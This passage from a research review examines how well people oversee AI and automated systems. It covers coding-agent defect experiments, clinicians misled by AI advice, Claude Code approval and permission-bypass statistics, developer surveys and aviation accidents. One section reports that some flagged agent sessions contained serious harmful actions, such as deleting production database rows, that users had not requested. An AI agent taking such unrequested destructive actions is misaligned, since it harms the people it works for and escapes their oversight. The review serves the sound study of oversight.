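To test whether trust makes people interrupt themselves, the researchers could offer everyone a diversion, such as Zhang's videos, and count how often they turned to it. Because participants would be randomly assigned to see the good record, any extra diversions in that group would result from the record, not from an existing tendency to trust machines. The record might still not work by increasing trust, since a good record can reduce checking in people whose trust has not changed.

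## Experiments with people who check AI output

In most of the experiments so far, participants knew what a failure would look like, such as a pointer outside its normal range. People who check an AI's code, diagnoses or grades often have to work out what might be wrong. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers gave people faulty advice or code that came from an AI, or was said to, and recorded whether they corrected it.

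### A coding agent with silent defects

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each participant completed six short tasks, such as calculating what members owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. A coding agent wrote the code, which had to pass an automatic check before the participant could hand it in. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told participants that the check covered only basic functions, so code could pass it and still be wrong.

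The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a silent defect, which participants could find only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running a suitable test. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which the researchers measured through ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly did to check, such as running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect, which is slightly stricter than the catch rate because spotting a defect without repairing it counts as a failure.

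Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40, they examined a risk that was relevant to the task. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised the defect. They fixed it in 26 of those 30 cases, and in two others through less targeted checking. The table shows where the checking stopped in the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect.

| Where the checking stopped | Missed defects |
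|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the required automatic check | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check on a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect, which the participant did not recognise | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The billing task shows how a sensible check can miss a defect. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the member should then owe nothing.

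Six misses were therefore clear cases of insufficient checking. In another 28, participants checked the code, but their checks could not have exposed the defect or were unlikely to. Telling these participants to check the code would have achieved little, because they had already done so and needed to know what to test.

Some of the general checks may still have been a form of complacency, since rerunning an example is quick and feels like diligence. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to deserve much effort. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, so a good record can't explain any complacency. Participants may have been reassured more by the automatic check than by the agent, and those who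 took a pass as proof that the code was correct made an omission error.

### Confidence, time and thoroughness

After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect. In the hardest task, the code wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. Only one participant in 12 fixed this, yet average confidence was 4.08. An organisation would therefore learn almost nothing about which reviews had failed by asking reviewers how confident they were.

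Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but mainly for comparing reviews by the same person. They averaged 4.14 after a fix and 3.49 after a miss. Participants had generally spent longer and run more tests when they rated themselves as more thorough than usual, but those who gave high ratings overall had not checked more than others. Participants gave the ratings after each task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

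Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect. Time was also a poor guide to success when comparing different tasks. Participants spent less time on the billing task (6.1 minutes) than on the merged classes (8.7 minutes), but nine of 12 fixed the billing defect.

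### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a failed check to make participants more careful in the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert, and that one correct task undid the effect.

The 11 cases came from only six participants, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Fading alertness alone doesn't easily explain the 9% catch rate, because participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure's effect had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for task difficulty, but the six participants may have been weaker programmers or less careful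 from the start.

A larger change came between the two halves of the experiment, after participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but when they had evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first half and 19 of 20 in the second. They also produced such evidence more often, although that increase could be due to chance.

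The results may have taught participants what sort of errors to expect, but practice with the tasks could also have helped. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. That was reasonable in an experiment, but reviewers at work seldom have such a strong reason to suspect a hidden error. Manzey's Berlin students, whose checking stayed almost complete after one early failure, had a further advantage because they had learned which readings would confirm each diagnosis, whereas the programmers had to think of a new test for every task.

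### An AI that gets worse during use

A system can also deteriorate while people are using it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues.

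The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them mentioned unprompted that the AI had become worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

Blind acceptance does not fully explain these figures. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so physicians could be right only by rejecting its answer, and on average they rejected it more than half the time. Many must have disagreed with the AI repeatedly without concluding that it had deteriorated. At the start, the AI was right 90% of the time but the physicians scored only 81%, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers.

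One group had to form its own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for preventing over-reliance, but this did not improve performance. In the last block, the group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so chance may explain some of that difference. Judging first can help only people whose own judgement is good, and the mismatched cues may have misled physicians before the AI's answer did.

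The fall in accuracy therefore has several possible causes. Help from the AI disappeared, its wrong answers misled people, and the last cases were themselves confusing. The physicians may also have tired, since the least reliable block came last. Comparing them with physicians who classified the same sounds without AI would help separate these causes. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that most real systems deteriorate less abruptly.

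### Wrong advice about scans

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed a similar weakness. They rated mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

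Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with a cancer risk estimate labelled as AI-generated. Trainees in their first three years chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy, in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. More advanced trainees, who had completed a period of work in breast imaging, did about equally well in both conditions (91% and 89%).

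The cases were written reports, so the trainees did not have to search an image for the relevant findings. The early trainees' errors were more likely to come from misjudging the findings than from failing to look for them. When the AI was wrong, the early trainees' median confidence in it was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 among the advanced trainees, which suggests they were less able to recognize its errors. However, nobody judged the cases without an AI estimate, so the drop from 77% to 45% combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, which inexperienced trainees may need more.

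Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, looked more closely at how people check advice. Fifty-six people with clinical training, from medical students to senior physicians, judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. They received advice that they believed came from an AI, and it was wrong for six of the X-rays. The researchers recorded whether participants zoomed in or inspected part of the image. Half the participants could also open a card that described where to look and what to look for, and the researchers counted opening it as a check.

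Participants without the card accepted the wrong advice 49% of the time. In about three quarters of these cases (37.5% of all wrong-advice cases), they had made no recorded check. In the rest, they had checked and accepted the advice anyway. But participants also rejected wrong advice without a recorded check in 34% of cases, presumably because they could see the problem without zooming in. Eye tracking supports this, since participants without the card looked back and forth between the wrong advice and the X-ray six times on average and spent about four seconds looking at the X-ray. Counting only clicks would therefore have overstated how often people failed to check.

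With the card, participants accepted wrong advice without a recorded check slightly less often (31%) and spent almost a second longer on the image. They rejected 57% of the wrong advice, compared with 51% without the card, but Han and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that the card made participants more accurate. Rejecting 57% is not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, but the wrong advice always came with the same six X-rays, which may have been unusually hard to read.

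An aid can also lead people to look more. In a pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, first with boxes that supposedly came from an AI and at least two weeks later without them. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists found the lesion sooner, but they then spent about five seconds longer on the X-ray and looked at more of the lungs. The reading with boxes always came first, so practice may partly explain why the radiologists were faster without them.

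The three radiologists responded very differently to the aid's mistakes. On 12 X-rays with an unmarked lesion and no misleading box, one radiologist was right twice with the aid and eight times without it, while the other two did slightly better with the aid. An average over all three would have hidden the first radiologist's serious problem. That radiologist also spent only about five seconds on each correctly marked X-ray, while the others spent 13 or more, but three people are too few to show that haste caused the omissions.

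### Knowing that an AI gave the advice

People in these experiments often accepted wrong advice, but the experiments don't show that they accepted it because it came from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether the source mattered with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's five answers, a list of which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In one version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI.

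When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.38 points if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap between the final and fair marks was 22% larger with the AI label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

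The label had a smaller effect than the proposal itself. Even when teachers believed that a score three points too low came from a colleague, they left almost half of the error uncorrected on average. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since the teachers only had to count the correct answers. Some may have disagreed that each answer was worth two points.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The paper likewise attributes most of the effect to beliefs about the AI's ability. But teachers rated ability after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the AI less able than a colleague even when it was harsh. The experiment therefore shows that the label changed their marking, but the reason remains uncertain.

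In another experiment, radiologists were more willing to correct an AI than a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied screening in which a second radiologist reviews the first reader's marks on a mammogram. The first reader was either a radiologist or an AI, and the second reader was told which in only half the cases. After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, the researchers found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a radiologist or an AI.

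Some of this difference may reflect the kind of errors the AI made, because the analysis allows for whether a reading is wrong but not for how obviously wrong it is. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses. An AI that makes more obvious mistakes will be easier to correct even if nobody is suspicious of it. Differences in the kind of error can't explain the benefit of knowing the first reader's identity, since the researchers decided at random when to reveal it.

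Before they began, the radiologists saw a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes and practised on ten cases, so they may have known better than the Greek teachers when to doubt it. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading (81%) than after a human one (85%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists could correct. The research team had ties to Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

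*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, yet put less effort into their own judgement when the AI was confident. Measuring how often people agree with an AI would not reveal both problems, because someone can disagree with it often and still do little checking.

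### Pauses, switches and fatigue

Guangrui Fan and colleagues tried to measure how much work it takes to check AI output. According to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their experiment, 60 people completed three Python tasks. They worked without AI or with the same AI model through one of three interfaces: suggestions within the code, a chat window or a structured way of writing requests. AI help made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload, but it also gave them output to verify.

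The researchers combined five signs of this extra work into an index of verification load: failures, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of code people rewrote, pauses and switches. Stress and fatigue rose over the session, and the index statistically accounted for part of that rise. This is consistent with checking being tiring, but fatigue could also have raised the index, since tired people may pause more and make more mistakes.

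A pause in typing can be a sign of either trouble or careful checking. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A manager who tried to lower reviewers' verification load by reducing pauses might discourage the checking that finds defects.

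The index combines switches with failures and rewriting, so a high score does not necessarily indicate attention fragmentation. The person may have had a difficult task and no interruptions. Fan and colleagues also observed switches without causing them. None of the experiments in this section varied how often people were interrupted, so their results cannot show whether interruptions made anyone miss an AI's error.

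Agents give people time to do other things. In the interviews that preceded the coding experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked. Another gave the agent a task, did something else and came back only to inspect the result. Under the memory for goals theory, someone who had just thought of testing an equal charge and refund could forget the idea during such a diversion, then return to the code and merely rerun the supplied example. Dissanayake and colleagues' method would class this as a general check, just as if the person had never thought of the right test. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to first ask everyone what they planned to test, then interrupt some participants at random.

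## Observation, usage records and surveys of supervisors at work

In a laboratory, researchers decide when to interrupt people and which errors to plant. In workplaces they can seldom do either, so they watch people, analyse software usage records or ask people about their habits. These methods let researchers study experienced people with real responsibilities, often over weeks.

### Interruptions on medication rounds

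A nurse giving out medicines does much the same job as a reviewer, comparing a written order with the drug, the dose and the patient. For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals as they gave 4,271 doses. Observers noted every interruption and procedural failure, such as not checking the patient's identity. The researchers compared these notes with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. The count therefore did not depend on nurses noticing or reporting their own mistakes.

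Nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3% of doses given without interruption and 38.9% of those with three interruptions. The share of doses with a procedural failure rose from 69.6% to 84.6%. After allowing for differences between hospitals and nurses, each interruption was associated with an estimated 12.7% more clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses made clinical errors as often as less experienced ones and had more procedural failures, which fits Altmann's suggestion that practice at a task does not help people recover their place in it.

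Memory for goals theory would predict skipped identity checks if nurses returned to the wrong step after an interruption. But an observer can't distinguish a check the nurse forgot from one she or he never meant to make. Nurses also skipped steps in more than two thirds of uninterrupted doses, so habit must explain many of the failures.

The evidence that interruptions cause clinical errors is also weaker than the rise to 38.9% suggests. Clinical errors occurred in 24.7% of all interrupted doses, a slightly lower rate than in uninterrupted ones. The higher rate appears only among doses with several interruptions, and just 175 doses had exactly three. A complicated dose takes longer to prepare, which gives colleagues more time to interrupt and the nurse more chances to make a mistake. Complexity could therefore increase both interruptions and errors, even if neither caused the other.

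Preventing interruptions would not eliminate most of the errors. Westbrook and colleagues point out that nurses made about three clinical errors for every ten doses they gave without interruption.

### Drivers' first month with partial automation

Drivers often distract themselves, whereas other people cause most of a nurse's interruptions. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten people a Volvo fitted with cameras. Its Pilot Assist system controls the car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with the system, drivers were more than twice as likely to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel as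 they were at the start.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed those ten drivers again as group A and added 19 more in groups B and C. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent on activities such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
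|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B did fewer of these things with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they did more. This pattern fits Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop, which predicts that a run of trouble-free trips gradually reduces checking. Complacency and attention fragmentation also coincide here, because a driver who picks up a phone watches the automation less and with more interruptions.

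However, the increases are based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist on motorways for only 0.6 hours in total, so the 24.7% represents about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities. One or two people could account for most of it. Group C did more than 80% of all the driving with Pilot Assist, and its drivers did other things about a third of the time from the beginning.

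Group C's drivers spent more time on motorways than those in groups A and B, and had newer software. In training, the researchers had emphasised the system's benefits to group C and its limits to the other two groups. The training might explain why group C was less cautious at the start, but so might the other differences.

Averages can also rise without anyone becoming less careful. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers in the first trial used the automation cautiously and then stopped using it, so less cautious drivers would account for more of the later figures. Drivers also choose when to use automation. Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 Tesla users for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, and they often switched the automation off because they expected it to fail. If the Volvo drivers did the same, they used Pilot Assist mainly on easier stretches of road,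 where distraction is less dangerous.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, found similar changes in 14 new users of Tesla's Autopilot. Around the moments when the car reminded them to pay attention, these drivers looked away from the road more as the month went on.

The Volvo footage does not show whether drivers became complacent. The researchers did not count the hazards drivers missed, and they classified a driver who was eating while looking ahead much like one who was reading. Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether people drive more safely with partial automation or without it.

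### Rail signallers who understood the automation

The Volvo drivers were mostly new to automation. For *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched 21 British railway signallers who had each supervised a program called Automated Route Setting for at least five years. The program sets the trains' routes from the timetable and decides which late train should go first. It does not show signallers its next decision, so those who expect a bad one have to set the route themselves before the program does, or block the program from that stretch of track.

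A researcher watched each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea, but nobody left the desk for as long as three minutes. Time spent monitoring ranged from 16% to 73%, and it varied widely even between signallers at the same workstation with nearly identical traffic.

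The signallers also rated 19 statements about the program. Balfe and colleagues compared those who had intervened most with those who had intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how the program worked and why it made its decisions, and they reported more trust in it. The two groups differed on only one of the six statements about the program's reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability when experts supervise an established system.

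The study cannot show that reliability matters less, because all the signallers supervised the same program. They all agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, so that statement could not distinguish those who intervened often from those who seldom did. The groups were also small, with eight signallers in one and five in the other. Comparing 19 statements across monitoring, intervention and quiet time gives 57 tests, of which about three would be statistically significant by chance. Nine were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

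It is harder to say whether the signallers who intervened least were supervising well. A signaller who can predict the program's mistakes needs to look only when one is likely, but one who only thinks they understand the program may leave it alone too often. Signallers who spent more time on other things were more likely to believe that the program was right when they were unsure of its decision, and Balfe and colleagues suggest they may have been complacent. To find out, the researchers would have needed a record of the program's bad decisions and which ones the signallers corrected.

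Even an observer in the room can't see attention directly. The researchers recorded whether signallers sat up or leaned back while monitoring, but sometimes couldn't tell whether a signaller with his hands behind his head was looking at the screens. Signallers often intervened straight after leaning back, so a relaxed posture did not mean they had stopped following the trains. A ninety-minute observation may also be too short to show how a signaller typically works. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, although the workstation was the same and trains ran smoothly both times.

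### Automatic approval and stopping an agent

Software can record the choices of far more people than researchers could watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on records from Claude Code. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

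Anthropic sees people change strategy as they gain experience, from approving each action to stepping in when they see a problem. If experience simply made them complacent, they should approve more and stop the agent less. The change could be a sensible use of attention, since a developer who no longer reads dozens of harmless requests has more time to watch for a serious mistake.

The extra interruptions have a simpler explanation, though. People who approve each action can halt the agent by refusing a request, but once they switch to automatic approval they can halt it only by interrupting it. Interruptions would therefore become more common even if people watched the agent no more closely than before. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start, or may use the agent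 for different work.

Anthropic describes the shift towards automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that it may partly reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences. The default setting at the time required people to approve every action, so anyone who wanted the agent to act more independently had to change it. Usage records show that people relied on automatic approval, but they don't show the attitude behind that reliance or how many of the agent's mistakes nobody stopped.

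### Approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when users approve one request after another and stop paying close attention. Anthropic's data on settings are more revealing than its 97% approval rate for permission prompts, because they show how many people stop the prompts from appearing.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking permission. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python code. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

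A broad approval rule can do more harm than a tired developer approving requests one by one. A developer who skims a request might still notice an alarming command, but a rule lets the same command run without anyone seeing it. The 97% figure covers only the requests still shown to developers, so it understates how much of the agent's work goes ahead without a refusal.

These settings also suggest how fragmentation could reduce checking. Each request for permission is an interruption, and Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds a day. A developer who wants to concentrate can stop the interruptions by removing the checks. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, one of its customers, towards bypassing the checks entirely, but this is a single example from a company promoting a replacement for permission requests. The settings files also do not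 record why anyone changed them, and some people may have written the rules because they had good reason to think the commands were safe.

People do approve harmful actions in real work. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The grading scale's example of a serious action was deleting rows from a production database. The 6.3% figure does not measure how often people miss dangerous requests, because flagged sessions are a small and unusual selection. Anthropic would also need to know how many harmful requests people refused.

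### More code, same share reversed

Records of what happens after a review come closer to measuring errors. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise.

This is some evidence against a collapse in the quality of review. If developers had started approving many changes that broke the product, they would probably have reversed a larger share. But if a team used to reverse 3 of 100 changes in a month and now reverses 6 of 200, the share is the same, while its customers may run into twice as many faulty changes each month.

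A change gets reversed only if reviewers miss a defect, someone notices it later, and the team decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. An error like the ignored refunds in Dissanayake and colleagues' billing task might go unnoticed for months, and the reversal rate would not include it during that time. The rate could also stay level if the AI wrote better code while reviewers checked it less. To separate the quality of the code from the quality of the review, researchers would have to examine a sample of approved changes for defects.

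### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Surveys can cover habits that leave no trace in a company's records. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked how carefully developers reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved its actions without close review. The two checks protect against different problems, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any sign of it in the finished code.

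Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey was too small to show that the two groups behave alike. The odds of often approving without close review could plausibly be anywhere from less than half as high to about 40% higher among the careful code reviewers than among the others.

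The 61% covers actions with very different risks. Respondents most commonly approved connections to the internet and other outside services without close review, with 36% of all respondents saying they often did so. The least common was reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%. Wu and colleagues stress that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or harmless, so they treat their figures as reports of a habit, not as mistakes.

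Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. They may be more careful in general, or may find an action easier to judge when they can see exactly what has changed. But of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap changed little after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents.

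Hearing about accidents is unlikely to make people careless. Developers who know more about security may be more willing to admit that they skip checks, or may rely on other protection. Some people also tick more boxes and choose higher ratings throughout a questionnaire, which would make the two answers rise together. Wu and colleagues could only partly rule this out.

Some developers may approve actions quickly because they plan to watch the results. In the survey, 57% said they monitored the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, which resembles the strategy Anthropic describes. But their reasons were mostly about getting the work right. While 65% had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, only 34% had because it was about to run a risky command. A rise in the number of stops is therefore poor evidence that people are catching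 dangerous actions.

### Interruptions and code that developers don't understand

Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The respondents also rated how mentally demanding they found ten parts of supervising agents. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks agreed more strongly that they approved such code (a correlation of 0.24), as did those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding (0.22). The other eight ratings had no clear relationship with approving such code.

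This is the closest the survey comes to evidence that complacency and fragmented attention occur together at work. The two demands that mattered both divide a supervisor's attention, and understanding unfamiliar code, which more developers found demanding, was not one of them. The connection is weak, though, with a correlation of 0.24. If developers were split into halves by how demanding they find monitoring alongside other tasks, about 58% of the more burdened half would be above average in agreeing that they approve code they don't understand, compared with about 42% of the less burdened half.

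Both correlations were only just statistically significant after Wu and colleagues corrected for the number of relationships they tested. They recruited some developers through social media and referrals and others through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Each correlation had the same sign in both groups, but the estimates for the social media and referral group were too imprecise to rule out a correlation of zero.

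Either problem could cause the other. Interruptions may leave people too little time or concentration to understand the code they approve. But approving code they don't understand may also make the agent harder to follow later, and so more demanding to monitor. Deadlines could cause both the demanding monitoring and the approvals, and developers who approved such code did report more pressure to keep up with colleagues. Wu and colleagues leave it to later research to test the hypothesis that demanding supervision leads to such approvals.

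The questions also do not quite measure complacency or attention fragmentation. Developers rated how demanding they found interruptions, not how often they were interrupted, so someone who struggles with five a day would give a higher rating than someone who easily handles 50. Approving code without fully understanding it is not necessarily complacency, because a developer might study the code for an hour, still not understand it and approve it anyway. Nobody checked whether the code contained errors.

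Recruiting was also difficult. The researchers received 583 responses and kept 203 after removing duplicates, responses that failed attention checks, and many that were suspiciously fast. Such screening is increasingly necessary because AI can now fill in questionnaires convincingly, but it may also have removed some developers who answered quickly and honestly.

### Tired supervisors

Supervising an agent can be tiring even when the agent saves work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of the ten parts of supervision very or extremely demanding. 69% agreed that people could not review code line by line as fast as agents produced it.

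A Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States extends this beyond programming. Rogelberg (2026) reports the results in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, an article in *Fortune*. Those whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Some said they made more small mistakes when they felt this way.

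Boston Consulting Group advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the problem and in the training and job redesign it recommends. The survey compares different people at one time. Jobs that call for close oversight of AI may have been more tiring before AI arrived, and exhausted people may feel that any oversight is heavy. The percentages are based on people's own ratings of their effort and fatigue, so a 12% increase in fatigue does not mean they caught 12% fewer errors.

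Fatigue could contribute to either failure. A tired supervisor may start fewer checks because each takes more effort, and Chen and colleagues found in the laboratory that mentally fatigued people took longer to resume an interrupted task. Rogelberg also quotes a software founder, Francesco Bonacci, who believes that capable AI tempts people to start too much at once: "The more you use it, the more fragmented your attention becomes." Bonacci himself ended up with a pile of half-finished projects. If that is common, people may become harder to protect from interruptions as their tools improve, since they create many of the competing tasks themselves. In the survey, workers reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools and much lower productivity when they used four or more. The survey did not test whether those with more tools switched tasks more often or missed more of the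 AI's errors.

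## Accident investigations

Surveys rarely link a supervisor's tiredness or workload to a particular missed error. Accident investigators start from the error and work backwards, often with second-by-second recordings of what the machine and the people did. In three officially investigated accidents, the people supervising an automated system were also attending to something else and may have relied on the system too much.

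### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet was preparing to land at Miami when a green light failed to come on. The light should have confirmed that the nose wheel was down and locked. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades while they looked into the problem. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to switch on the autopilot. About six minutes later the aircraft flew into the ground, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

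In *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 368 | The captain orders the autopilot on |
| 288 | The nose dips slightly and the aircraft starts to lose 100 feet |
| 160 | The first of several cuts in engine power starts the final descent |
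| 94 | A half-second chord signals that the aircraft is 250 feet off its set altitude; nobody remarks on it |
| 32 | An air traffic controller, whose screen shows 900 feet, asks how things are going |
| 7 | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |

The autopilot could hold a set altitude, but a push of 15 to 20 pounds on the control wheel would cancel that function and leave the rest of the autopilot running. It would then only keep the nose at a steady angle. The only signs were a light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the pilots' panels. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the wheel while turning to send the second officer below to inspect the nose gear. It also believed that one or both pilots later cut the power on purpose to slow down, perhaps counting on the autopilot to hold the altitude.

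The recordings show that the captain and first officer discussed the light for more than two minutes and that nobody responded to the chord, but not where anyone was looking. The NTSB's finding that the crew did not hear the chord is inferred from their lack of response.

It is even less certain what the pilots thought of the autopilot. The NTSB wrote of "overreliance" on automatic equipment, but in a general passage that drew on other pilots' testimony. Its statement of probable cause mentions only the failure to monitor the instruments and the crew's preoccupation with the light. The pilots certainly relied on the autopilot, since both worked on the light while the autopilot flew the plane. But they may not have known how easily they could switch off the altitude function. Eastern did not allow its pilots to fly in the mode the autopilot had dropped into, and only 280 of the captain's nearly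 30,000 flight hours were on this type of aircraft. The captain also never assigned anyone to watch the instruments.

One interruption may have helped the crew correct the first loss of 100 feet. They corrected it about 30 seconds after it began, when a controller had just asked for a new heading and the first officer had to use the autopilot panel.

The controller who later saw 900 feet on the screen was also supervising automation. That system sometimes displayed wrong altitudes for up to three sweeps of the radar, and this poor record, rather than a good one, led the controller to discount a correct reading. The controller asked a mild question, got a normal reply and went back to five other flights.

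### Spanair 5022

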